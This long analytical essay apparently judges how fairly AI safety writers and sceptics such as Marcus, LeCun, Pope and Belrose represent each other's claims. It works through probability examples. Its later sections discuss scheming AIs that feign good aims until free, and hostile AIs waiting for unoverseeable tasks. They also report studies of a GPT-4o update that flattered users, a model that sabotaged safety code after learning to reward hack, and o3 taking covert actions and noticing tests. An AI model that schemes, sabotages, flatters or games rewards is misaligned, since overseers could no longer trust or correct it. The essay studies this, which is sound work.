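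Other parts of the post misreport the essay. oliviahelens describes Narayanan and Kapoor as denying that intelligence exists, but they wrote that it is ill-defined and that nobody can measure it on one scale. The blogger's objection still applies to that claim, because the blogger also argues that a quality with many dimensions can still have an order, and that any reader is smarter than a mouse. The post also treats the catastrophic risks they discuss as if all of them involved a rogue AI, and presents engineered pathogens as a danger they neglected. They discussed misuse at length, called the risk of bioweapons "real", and proposed restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment. The blogger could argue that this is not enough, but they did not ignore the subject.

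The blogger claims that events are already refuting both of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. As evidence, the blogger says that language models have overtaken the median public forecaster and may match superforecasters by mid-2027, that GPT-4 usually out-argued people in one-to-one debates when it had personal information about them, and that chatbots have been linked to several suicides. But the predictions compare AI with trained humans, and neither the public nor ordinary debaters are trained. Only the suicides involve people acting against their own interest, and they cannot show whether an AI is better than a trained manipulator at getting people to do that.

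The post's best objection concerns Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it isn't useful to call an AI smarter than a person who is using one. oliviahelens replies that this is true almost by construction, because any improvement in the AI also improves the assisted human. In chess, teams of a person and a computer could beat the strongest programs until around 2013, when the person stopped contributing anything. People could still have said that no computer was better than a human with a computer, without indicating who was choosing the moves. This objection applies less to the forecasting prediction, because it allows the human teams only "simple automated tools".

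## Marcus and LeCun: refuting an example and refuting a claim

Many replies to two other sceptics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, cite the abilities of newer models. Both men illustrate general claims about language models with questions that models get wrong, or that they expect models to get wrong. When a later model answers such a question correctly, safety writers may report that the general claim has been refuted.

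Suppose Vega, from the court interpreter example, writes that translation software mixes people up when a witness quotes somebody else. As an example, she says it turned "He told me I was lying" into "I told him he was lying". A year later, a new version translates the sentence correctly, and Lund announces that Vega was wrong. He is right if she predicted that no software would ever manage that sentence. But if she meant it as one example of a type of error, he needs to try new sentences of the same kind, because the developer may have trained the software on hers.

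Let G be the claim that the software lacks the general skill. A correct answer multiplies the odds on G by

P(correct | G) / P(correct | not G).

Suppose software would get Vega's published sentence right 70% of the time without the skill, because the sentence may have been in its training data, and 90% of the time with the skill. One success then lowers the odds on G by only about a fifth. If software would get a new sentence right only 20% of the time without the skill, and still 90% with it, one success cuts the odds by more than three quarters, and three independent successes cut them to about a hundredth of their starting value. So examples can refute a general claim, but new examples are much stronger evidence than the ones the critic published.

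### What Marcus said about the wall

Marcus published his best-known criticism, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, would be a small part of what trustworthy AI needs. He thought researchers would very likely have to combine it with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to codes that stand for things.

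He had several reasons. OpenAI's research on scaling measured how well larger models predict words, which he did not consider a measure of comprehension. Studies at DeepMind and elsewhere suggested that size helped much less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, a symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. He also described a story that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3, in which somebody pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead."

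A later model that lets the drinker live corrects one illustration but has little bearing on whether trustworthy AI needs symbols. Better models are a good answer to the title, though, because "hitting a wall" suggests that progress is about to stop. They also count against Marcus's more tentative remark that deep learning might already be near a point of diminishing returns. He had earlier written in *Deep Learning* that the method "may well be approaching a wall", and said he had anticipated this in 2012. A safety writer can fairly complain that a forecast repeated for a decade without a date is hard to prove wrong.

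### Running the failed prompts again

In *My Bet*, from June 2022, Scott Alexander, who later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, tested Marcus's examples on a newer version of GPT-3. He judged that it got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He also gave it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, taken from an MIT Technology Review article by Marcus and Davis. In the grape juice example, the new model now had the drinker take a sip to see whether the juice spoiled the taste. Alexander also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's own examples by hand, and concluded that it had not.

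Alexander argued that Marcus's examples could not show that GPT was a scientific revolution away from human-like intelligence, since each of them disappeared within a year or two. He didn't claim to have refuted Marcus, and wrote that GPT might be that far away, just as somebody could fix a flaw in ELIZA, a primitive chatbot, without giving it anything like human intelligence. He also wrote that the objectors always claim pattern-matchers "will never complete" the next set of tasks, though he quoted nobody saying "never". But Marcus reproduced this account of the cycle and called it "not altogether" inaccurate.

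Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, replied that what matters is whether the general type of failure recurs, not whether a model still fails on the exact strings he and Davis had tested. He granted that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly. He also relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the prompts the old version got wrong, and so could not have noticed if the new version did worse on others.

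This objection is strong. If a model answers every prompt correctly half the time, at random, and a tester reruns only the prompts it failed, it will get about half of them right without having improved. Marcus and Davis reran their whole list and reported the results in Communications of the ACM. In 2020, GPT-3 had got 45% clearly right, 45% clearly wrong and 10% borderline. In 2022 the figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The new version gave fewer absurd answers, but it also got wrong some questions that the old one had got right. For example, GPT-3 had once answered that six frogs, minus two, plus three, make seven, and it now answered five.

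### "Prove" and "evidence"

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed. He argued that GPT-3, with about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, reasoned noticeably better, and that it was odd to conclude from this that no such system could ever match the brain.

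In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus accused Alexander of a straw man. The original version of Alexander's post said Marcus claimed that GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus replied that he weighs evidence and never claims proof. His 2020 article on GPT-2 had called the failures "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches".

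The charge is partly right. Alexander's reply that nobody has ruled out scaling refutes the claim that Marcus had ruled it out, but not the advice to invest in alternatives. His other objection, that steady improvement makes the failures weak evidence, does apply to what Marcus wrote. In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander explained that he had used "prove" loosely and had changed the wording because Marcus felt misrepresented. The edited post still describes Marcus as concluding that the results show nothing like GPT "will ever be able to imitate the brain". That summary is also too strong.

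Marcus also complained that Alexander made him look like a lone crusader, and listed other critics, including Bender and Gebru. Alexander answered that he was debating Marcus because Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days. Answering one critic is not a misrepresentation unless the writer presents him as the whole opposition.

The two then gave probabilities. Alexander thought there was a 40% chance that the first AGI would need no further paradigm shift, only additions such as sensors and longer inputs. He gave a 66% chance that AGI would arrive without anyone deliberately adding the symbolic systems that Marcus recommends. Marcus put these chances at 10% and 20%. Neither thought the matter settled, and they disagreed less than a reader would guess from the argument about "prove".

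### The bet about pictures

Alexander bet against a commenter called Vitor, not against Marcus. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often mixed up the parts of a request, for example by putting lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Vitor thought the fault was fundamental and that truly solving it would require human-level AI. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms they agreed in June 2022. On June 1, 2025, they would give the best available model five prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

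In September 2022, Alexander claimed that Google's Imagen had already won him the bet. Graders at Surge, a data-labelling company, judged that it had succeeded on only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they judged that DALL-E 3 had succeeded on two. On the final date, GPT-4o got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

The test was easy to pass. A model that draws a request correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one good image in ten, and so about a 77% chance of passing at least three of five prompts. Alexander says GPT-4o's images were right on the first try, which is much better than that. The result therefore refutes Vitor's forecast on terms Vitor accepted.

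Alexander drew a wider conclusion from it. He wrote that whenever people had said AI could never do something without "real understanding", AI had gone on to do it through better pattern-matching. He gave Marcus's 2020 article as an example, saying that Marcus had "declared that scaling had failed". Marcus had written that the experiment had failed "so far", and he was writing about the idea that a system can learn language with no built-in knowledge. Dropping "so far" makes a judgement about GPT-2 sound like a judgement about every later model.

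In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. He added that developers could have trained models on Alexander's prompts, which had been public for three years, and that Alexander had not addressed this.

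Marcus's criticism of the inference is sound, but his summary of Alexander is incomplete. Alexander did open by describing the bet as one that AI would "master image compositionality". But he ended with his own failed test, a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. He admitted that a smart person could follow such a prompt at any length, and attributed the failure to something like limited working memory. Marcus does not mention this test. Three years earlier, according to a reader's comment under a post by Marcus (2022), Alexander had also said he did not want to claim that Imagen had fully mastered the skill.

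### LeCun's object on a table

LeCun's general claim is that machines need to learn how the world works largely by observing it. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The teenager already knows that a car turned towards a cliff will go over the edge, while a machine with no model of the world would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times to learn this.

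Later in the interview, LeCun gave the example that became famous. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He said he believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

Chatbots soon answered such questions easily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence soon, cited the remark in *Situational Awareness* (2024) as one of several cases of sceptics being quickly proved wrong. He wrote that LeCun had predicted that even GPT-5000 would be unable to reason about physical interactions with the real world, and replied that GPT-4 did so with ease.

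Unlike Marcus, LeCun had predicted this very failure for every future model of the kind, so it was fair to point out that the prediction was wrong. But Aschenbrenner's wording dropped the condition that the model learns only from text, and it replaced one missing fact with a whole ability. The second change is close to what LeCun meant, because he plainly offered the table as a typical case. But one typical case cannot settle whether models have the whole ability. Transcripts of the interview, which explain what happens to the object, are now online, so a better test would use a situation that LeCun never described.

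LeCun's own reasoning is about quantity. In 2024 he told Fridman that a language model's training text comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and if the eyes pass on 20 million bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes,

or about fifty times as much. The weak point of this comparison is that much visual data is repetitive, and a byte of text may say more about the world than a byte of video. A correct answer about tables doesn't address the comparison either way.

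Some safety writers reported LeCun's views more carefully. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a LessWrong post, consists mostly of quotations from that 2024 conversation, although its author disagrees with some of what LeCun says. Another post, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, responds to a forum comment's account of his arguments, and its author admits to not having checked LeCun's writings in detail. A secondhand account is a poor basis for a rebuttal, but the admission helps readers judge how far to trust the post.

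LeCun had himself interpreted a sceptic's examples too narrowly. According to Marcus in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, LeCun said in 2019 that Marcus's examples of GPT-2's mistakes only showed that it had not been trained to do maths. Marcus had meant them as evidence that GPT-2 lacked a model of how events unfold.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, with ordinary versions of those models. Instead of existing maths problems, which a model may have seen in training, they used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

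The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely, and the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought. Giving them the solution method did not help much. The researchers concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

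Marcus discussed the results in a post called *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* He took them to confirm what he had argued since the 1990s, that neural networks generalize well to cases like their training data but break down outside it. He conceded that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but said we build computers to do such things reliably. He wrote that other forms of deep learning might still succeed.

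Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about extinction from AI, complained in his LessWrong reply, *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, that the researchers had asked models to list every move of a long solution and then called any slip an inability to reason. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, wrote in another LessWrong reply, *Beware General Claims about "Generalizable Reasoning Capabilities"*, that people have long inferred deep limits of neural networks from failures on toy problems, and that such failures are weak evidence about the abilities we care about.

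The arithmetic supports part of Mowshowitz's complaint. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. A model that gets each move right with probability q completes the ten-disc puzzle with probability q¹⁰²³, which is about three in 100,000 at q = 0.99. A model that makes one mistake in a hundred moves therefore fails almost as often as one that doesn't understand the puzzle. Critics also found that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles, another of the four types, had no solution. Limits on answer length explain less of the failure, because models were already failing on puzzles whose solutions fit within those limits.

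"An inability to reason" overstates the paper, which reported that the reasoning models did better at medium difficulty and said only that they "may" face fundamental barriers. The summary is more an exaggeration than a straw man, because the objection about slips still counts against the paper's actual conclusion. Chan's objection does not depend on any exaggeration. He also did not need a newer model that solves ten discs, because he was attacking the step from the puzzles to reasoning in general. Marcus can reply that a program that slips once in a hundred moves is unreliable, and he had been asking for reliability.

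### How sceptics understate what models can do

Some critics of AI have kept reporting failures after newer systems had overcome them. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University and later at Anthropic, documented this habit in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). In one of his cases, a 2017 experiment, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Researchers kept citing this as a weakness of current technology after much better systems had appeared. Bowman blamed a well-meant wish to counter hype. He warned that false claims about limits damage the credibility researchers need to deal with present harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants, and leave society less prepared for more powerful systems.

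The pattern Bowman described in specialists' papers also occurs in popular writing. Marcus and Davis's 2020 magazine article printed six examples, all failures, although GPT-3 had got 45% of their full list clearly right. They linked to the list, but most magazine readers would have seen only the failures. In Nautilus, Marcus described Bender and Gebru's parrots as "repeating a lot, understanding little", although the 2021 paper had them stitching words together.

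Marcus also misquoted Alexander. He wrote that Alexander accused him of having a "shtick", and added that this was "his word, not mine". Alexander had used the word about GPT-3, in a joke about being a pattern-matcher himself. That mistake is harmless, but Marcus also summarized Alexander as arguing that AGI "will be here soon enough". Alexander had not said this in that post, and the summary turns his prediction about particular flaws into one about AGI.

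### The claims in late 2026

Whether a summary is fair doesn't settle whether the claim it summarizes is true. Since these exchanges, events have gone against some of what the sceptics said. The strongest evidence comes from problems that models cannot have memorized. In 2025, Marcus cited poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of such puzzles, as a sign that compositionality remained unsolved. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. A safety writer who cites these results is addressing the sceptics' broader claim rather than correcting a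 single published example.

Sceptics have responded by conceding more about performance. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who was not a co-author of the parrot paper, lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad among AI's recent achievements, but denies that systems which appear to understand language do so as humans do. Expansión reported that Marcus disputed in September that Astra is AGI. That same month, according to Alliancy, LeCun called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in which he said the same. He believes machines can get there some other way.

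Marcus predicts that at the end of 2027 it will still be easy to find counterexamples like the one-armed person and the five-legged dog, because of limits inherent in LLMs. His older promises are harder to settle. He said he would post a video admitting his mistake if "GPT-10" could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters, as long as it was just a bigger GPT-3. No leading system meets that condition, because companies no longer train models only to predict text and also let models run programs. His disagreement with Alexander about paradigm shifts is hard to settle for the same reason. Marcus remarked in 2022 that if the first AGI were half language model and half symbolic system, both sides would be tempted to claim that they had won.

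## The AI optimists: how far their claims reach

The optimists Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose do not share Marcus and LeCun's doubt that language models can become as capable as people. Pope is more confident in present methods than Yudkowsky is. Pope and Belrose made their case in three essays in 2023 and 2024.

A careless opponent could present the AI optimists' low estimate of the chance of catastrophe as a denial of any danger, apply a claim about today's training methods to every future AI, or refute one weak argument and treat their whole case as answered. Well-known safety writers mostly avoid these faults in their replies, and some of the mistakes they do make are in the opposite direction.

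### Pope's answer to a podcast

In 2023 Yudkowsky said on the podcast Bankless that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope, an alignment researcher, went through the interview in order in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He estimated the chance of doom at around 5%. He presented most of his arguments as reasons to reject Yudkowsky's view that alignment is impossible "in the current paradigm". Pope meant neural networks trained mainly to predict data, then with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want.

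Pope also argued that this paradigm will last. He listed eleven other things researchers had tried, such as networks that edit their own parameters. He wrote that most of them don't work very well, and that the ones that do usually combine easily with existing alignment techniques. He expected the remaining difficulties to be ordinary engineering problems.

The longest part of Pope's essay is about evolution, Yudkowsky's central example. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it produced people who want ice cream. Yudkowsky concludes that training an AI towards one goal can easily leave it with another. Pope replies that evolution acts on the genome, which only sets up the brain's learning process, much as training code sets up a neural network's. A person's values form later, in the connections between neurons, which correspond to the network's parameters. Pope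 therefore sees prehistoric and modern people as two systems of the same design that learned from different experiences, rather than one system that was trained in one environment and then used in another. People like ice cream because they ate some and their brains rewarded them for it. Pope's lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

Pope added that this is not easy, since the reward often comes from another trained network whose exact behaviour its makers don't know. One commenter asked whether he was proposing to use the "true reward function". Pope answered that he was proposing nothing and was only denying that ice cream illustrates a failure that matters for alignment.

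He also denied that alignment resembles computer security, where an attacker looks for the one flaw. Nobody attacks a training run like that, so he thought a technique that produces an AI with human-compatible values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution. That is too generous, because if a hundred developers each used the technique once, the chance of at least one bad AI would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Pope suggested in a footnote that developers could run the training several times and have the results check one another. Three independent runs would all fail only one time in a million. But he argued in the same essay that similar training produces similar networks, so the runs would probably tend to fail together.

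### Yudkowsky's complaints

Yudkowsky said on the podcast that the Go program AlphaGo Zero improved very fast without being a system that "gets smarter as you run it", as people do over their lives. Pope said this was wrong because models get smarter as developers train them. Yudkowsky commented that Pope had "completely misunderstood" him. He had meant that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody uses it after training.

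Yudkowsky was right that he had written about running a system, so Pope's evidence about training refuted a claim Yudkowsky had not made. Pope then added the correction to his essay, conceded that it fitted Yudkowsky's earlier writing, and argued against the corrected claim. He wrote that developers could let a model learn while people use it, but choose not to because it costs more and would let users corrupt the model.

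Yudkowsky also found it strange that anybody would answer an unrehearsed podcast for lay listeners when he had published a fuller case, *A List of Lethalities*. This amounts to a charge of weak-manning, which fails for the argument about evolution because Pope had quoted and answered the relevant item on that list seven months earlier. Pope remarked that his earlier post had drawn less than 5% of the comments that the new one got in a day.

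The charge has more force against Pope's reply to Yudkowsky's strawberry example. Yudkowsky had said that it would be hard to get an AI to copy a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope objected that nobody could raise a human being whose values revolve around copying strawberries "and nothing else". But in the passage Pope quotes, Yudkowsky asks only for the strawberry and an intact world, and an AI with many other values could provide both. A few paragraphs later, Pope himself describes such an AI, with broad aims that people direct towards the strawberry problem. He says that this would not count as "strawberry alignment", although it would meet the requirement Yudkowsky stated.

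Pope also quoted an old post in which Yudkowsky mocked people who expected intelligence to emerge from neural networks because brains have neurons too. A commenter called this a misrepresentation because Yudkowsky was attacking the analogy, not predicting that neural networks would fail. Pope had noted the distinction in a parenthesis, but he still used the quotation to place Yudkowsky among the cynics whom deep learning had proved wrong, which the passage alone is too weak to support.

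### "AI is easy to control"

Later in 2023 Pope and Belrose published "AI is easy to control" on the AI Optimists website. They left the pessimists' arguments for another document and compared AIs with people. Nobody can rewrite the connections in a child's brain, so parents rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most children turn out reasonably decent. Developers can read every parameter of an AI and change it by gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to improve its score. They can also repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting the AI's memory each time. Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill us, gradient descent would tend to turn the circuitry behind the plan into something that improves performance.

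Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their description of the 1% danger as "a tail risk worth considering", so his readers can see that they don't deny it. He also says that he is responding to a few points and not offering a comprehensive rebuttal, so he does not treat one argument as the whole case. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, was slightly less exact when he wrote "<1% doom" in a comment. The slip is harmless because he thinks that AIs with human-level abilities would by default carry a risk of perhaps 15%, which contradicts 1% just as much.

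Byrnes's main objection to the 1% estimate is that an easy method of control would not be enough, because some people would not use it. Byrnes expects somebody to build an AI that badly wants to win a war or make money, or to do so just to see what happens. Others will trust a guardrail that doesn't work. Belrose answered that the 1% left out "misuse-flavored failure modes". She added that good people have more or less kept bad people under control for millennia, and that good AIs should manage the same with rogue ones. The two sides were therefore partly estimating different things. But leaving out misuse doesn't answer Byrnes's whole objection, since a developer who trusts a bad guardrail is making a mistake, not misusing anything.

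They also disagreed about which systems the essay covered. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to work more like a brain, which keeps learning while it thinks and separates what it expects from what it wants. His "understanding" was that Pope and Belrose expected future AI to be trained much like today's language models. Under that assumption, he found many of their claims plausible, along with more pessimistic accounts. He asked them to say clearly that they would disavow the essay if AI developed differently.

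Belrose, speaking only for herself, replied in the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*: "I flatly deny that our arguments depend on AGI being anything like an LLM." She thinks the arguments hold for almost any AI that developers can adjust from the inside. If an AI keeps learning after release, developers can include that learning in their experiments. A safety writer can therefore correctly say that Belrose expects nearly every kind of future AI to be controllable. Byrnes had made her claim narrower, and so easier to defend, than it was. Since he marked the reading as his own, it was neither a straw man nor a misquotation.

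Sam Marks, a safety researcher, made a similar guess in the same thread. He thought that Pope and Belrose probably had in mind AIs about as capable as people, and he was very optimistic about those himself. Greenblatt corrected him by quoting the essay's claim that "even superhuman AI" will remain more controllable than humans, since each generation of controllable AIs can help to control the next. Marks then said this step was probably his biggest disagreement with them and asked for an argument for it.

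Greenblatt explained how the chain could break. Suppose the most developers can do is prevent each generation from causing a catastrophe while they get useful work out of it. If the AIs smarter than people are secretly hostile, they could wait for a task too hard for anyone to oversee. Greenblatt checked what the essay said, and this objection applies to its broadest claim.

The term "white box" caused more confusion. Nate Soares, who admits in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that he had only skimmed the essay, objected to it because there is a "huge gap" between having a model's weights and understanding them. Pope and Belrose were claiming that developers can inspect and adjust the weights, which does not require understanding them. His objection therefore does not rebut the label, but it does bear on how much hope the label justifies, because developers who cannot interpret a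 network may not notice that an adjustment has gone wrong. Byrnes suggested that everyone stop using the term and agree that it might take decades to explain why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana", but that its developers can read and adjust all of its billions of weights.

Pope and Belrose propose testing AIs in many simulated environments. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* replies that a clever AI with aims of its own would not mistake a simulation for a real chance to take over. This objection does not misread their proposal, and Pope and Belrose need to answer it.

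### The counting argument

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share our aims while it plans to escape and gain power. The argument, which they take from a report by the safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, is that a schemer could want almost anything, because nearly any goal gives it a reason to behave well until it is free. An AI that doesn't scheme must, by definition, have harmless motives. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training should be more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

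The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form with an important condition: if there are many more Xs than Ys, then "absent any strong reason to expect Ys" we will probably get an X. Let S be the number of scheming goals and H the number of harmless ones, and let a and b measure how readily training settles on any single goal of each kind. Then

P(schemer) = aS / (aS + bH).

If there are a thousand scheming goals for each harmless one, and training is equally likely to produce any given goal of either kind (a = b), the probability of a scheming goal is 99.9%. If training is 100,000 times as likely to produce any given harmless goal as any given scheming one, that probability falls to about 1%. We can infer little from the count until we know something about a and b.

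Belrose and Pope argue that counting possible solutions has already led to a wrong prediction in a similar case. A large network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, most of them useless on new data. Theorists therefore expected large networks to memorize their examples and learn nothing general. In practice these networks generalize well, so training strongly favours the useful solutions.

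The optimists' opening summary of the counting argument leaves out the condition about a strong reason. A defender of the argument could call that a distortion, but the charge fails the side-by-side test because the optimists object that there is a strong reason to expect the good outcome. They also quote Carlsmith's version, which contains the words "other things equal".

A better complaint is that showing equal weights are absurd refutes only Carlsmith's strict argument, which gives every goal equal weight. According to his separate "hazy" argument, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. But Belrose and Pope recognized this distinction and used the example of memorization against the hazy argument too. One commenter objected that engineers avoid memorization today because they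 encountered it and developed remedies, which nobody has yet done for scheming. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison, but it doesn't show that Belrose and Pope misread Carlsmith. Carlsmith himself welcomed the essay and said that theoretical arguments about scheming had received too little attention.

Training sometimes produces the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the end. Collecting the coin and running right had earned the same reward in training, and the program had learned to run right. This one result doesn't show how often training goes wrong, but "no evidence" is too strong a verdict on the hazy argument.

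The title is also too broad in another way. In its text, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* calls counting "a central reason" to expect scheming, which leaves room for others, and Carlsmith's report discusses several. Scheming is also only one route to catastrophe. Byrnes's reply, for example, describes people building reckless AIs, a danger that doesn't depend on scheming. Anyone who cites the title as a refutation of the case for catastrophe reduces that case to a weak man, but Belrose and Pope do not do this in their summary of Carlsmith.

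### Does training give models the values their makers intend?

Much of the optimists' case depends on an empirical claim. Pope wrote in *My Objections* that developers' success in giving a model some tendency "roughly follows the amount of available data" that demonstrates it. There are many examples of people acting on human values and practically none of people copying strawberries, so he expects human values to be much easier to instil than a goal of copying strawberries. He made the claim about deep learning and did not say that it works perfectly. He wrote that ChatGPT's alignment kept the vast majority of ordinary conversations where OpenAI wanted them but failed quickly against a clever user. It is therefore fair to say Pope thinks that training usually instils the intended behaviour, but it would be a straw man to say he thinks it always does.

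The laboratories have since published evidence on both sides. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The case fits the worry Marks raised in his comment on the 2023 essay, that what looks good to the people rating a model may differ from what they want. It also fits Pope's account of ice cream, because OpenAI rewarded flattery and got more of it, though OpenAI had not meant to reward it and did not notice in time.

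Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) is harder for the optimists to explain. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that allowed the cheating. It learned to cheat, as Pope would predict, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When it worked on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Pope had said that a rewarded learner will tend to do "similar stuff", and sabotage is only loosely similar to cheating. The researchers did find a remedy within ordinary training. When they told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

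OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a more encouraging result in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Extra training cut the rate at which OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions in their tests, such as hiding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. The 0.4% is the share of test situations in which one AI behaved badly, so it isn't directly comparable to Pope's 99%, which was the share of trained AIs that have good values. The models sometimes recognized that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

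These reports refute any claim that training works reliably, though not the claim that it usually works. Belrose and Pope need something close to reliability to support estimates as low as 1%. The reports bear less directly on the estimates themselves, because a model can flatter or cheat often without a catastrophe being close.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) address that gap in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique from November 2025. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their book's thesis with "vague theoretical arguments", parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They chose the book because the safety community has no standard argument, and they considered it the closest thing to one. This is a sound way to avoid a weak man, provided that they don't claim to have answered everyone else. Marks's worry about raters was specific enough for experiments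 to test, and so is Greenblatt's claim that hostile AIs would wait for tasks that nobody can oversee.

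## Explaining critics by their motives

A motive claim is a statement about why someone holds a view. A writer can make one instead of answering the view or as well as answering it. For example, explaining why Belrose and Pope would want to believe their argument about scheming is easier than finding the weak step in it. A motive claim need not distort the view. Lund could report Vega's forecast about court interpreters word for word and then attribute it to envy. But readers who accept that Vega is envious may not ask whether her forecast is right.

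### When a motive bears on an argument

Suppose Vega tells a reporter that translation software is unsafe in court, and gives no reasons. The reporter has to decide how far to trust her. Her statement multiplies the odds that the software is unsafe by

P(she says so | unsafe) / P(she says so | safe).

An independent expert might call the software unsafe 90% of the time if it is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe, a likelihood ratio of 9. If an interpreters' union pays Vega, she might call it unsafe 95% of the time if it is unsafe and 80% of the time if it is safe. The ratio is then about 1.2, and the reporter has learned almost nothing. Lund may fairly mention the union's money, because Vega is asking people to take her word.

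Then she publishes 200 court recordings beside the software's translations. Anyone who speaks both languages can check them, and the union's money doesn't affect whether a translation is correct. The payment is still relevant to what readers can't check, such as whether she left out recordings that the software translated well, and Lund can ask her for those. If he only points out that the union paid her, he has not responded to her evidence.

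Motives can also make a speaker more credible. If the union had paid Vega and she had declared the software safe, the reporter would have good reason to believe her.

### Hinton's remark about Gebru

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On May 2, Jake Tapper interviewed him on CNN (2023) and asked about Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over the paper "Stochastic Parrots". Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives both accounts. Google wanted its employees' names off the paper, and Gebru set conditions and said she would consider resigning if Google did not meet them. She says Google then fired her, and Google says she resigned.

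Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers like her. Hinton answered that their concerns were "rather different" from his and that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious as" the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

Hinton was ranking two dangers. He did not say why Gebru held her views, or that she was wrong about anything, so he made no claim about her motives. But he answered Tapper poorly, because Tapper had asked about Hinton's conduct.

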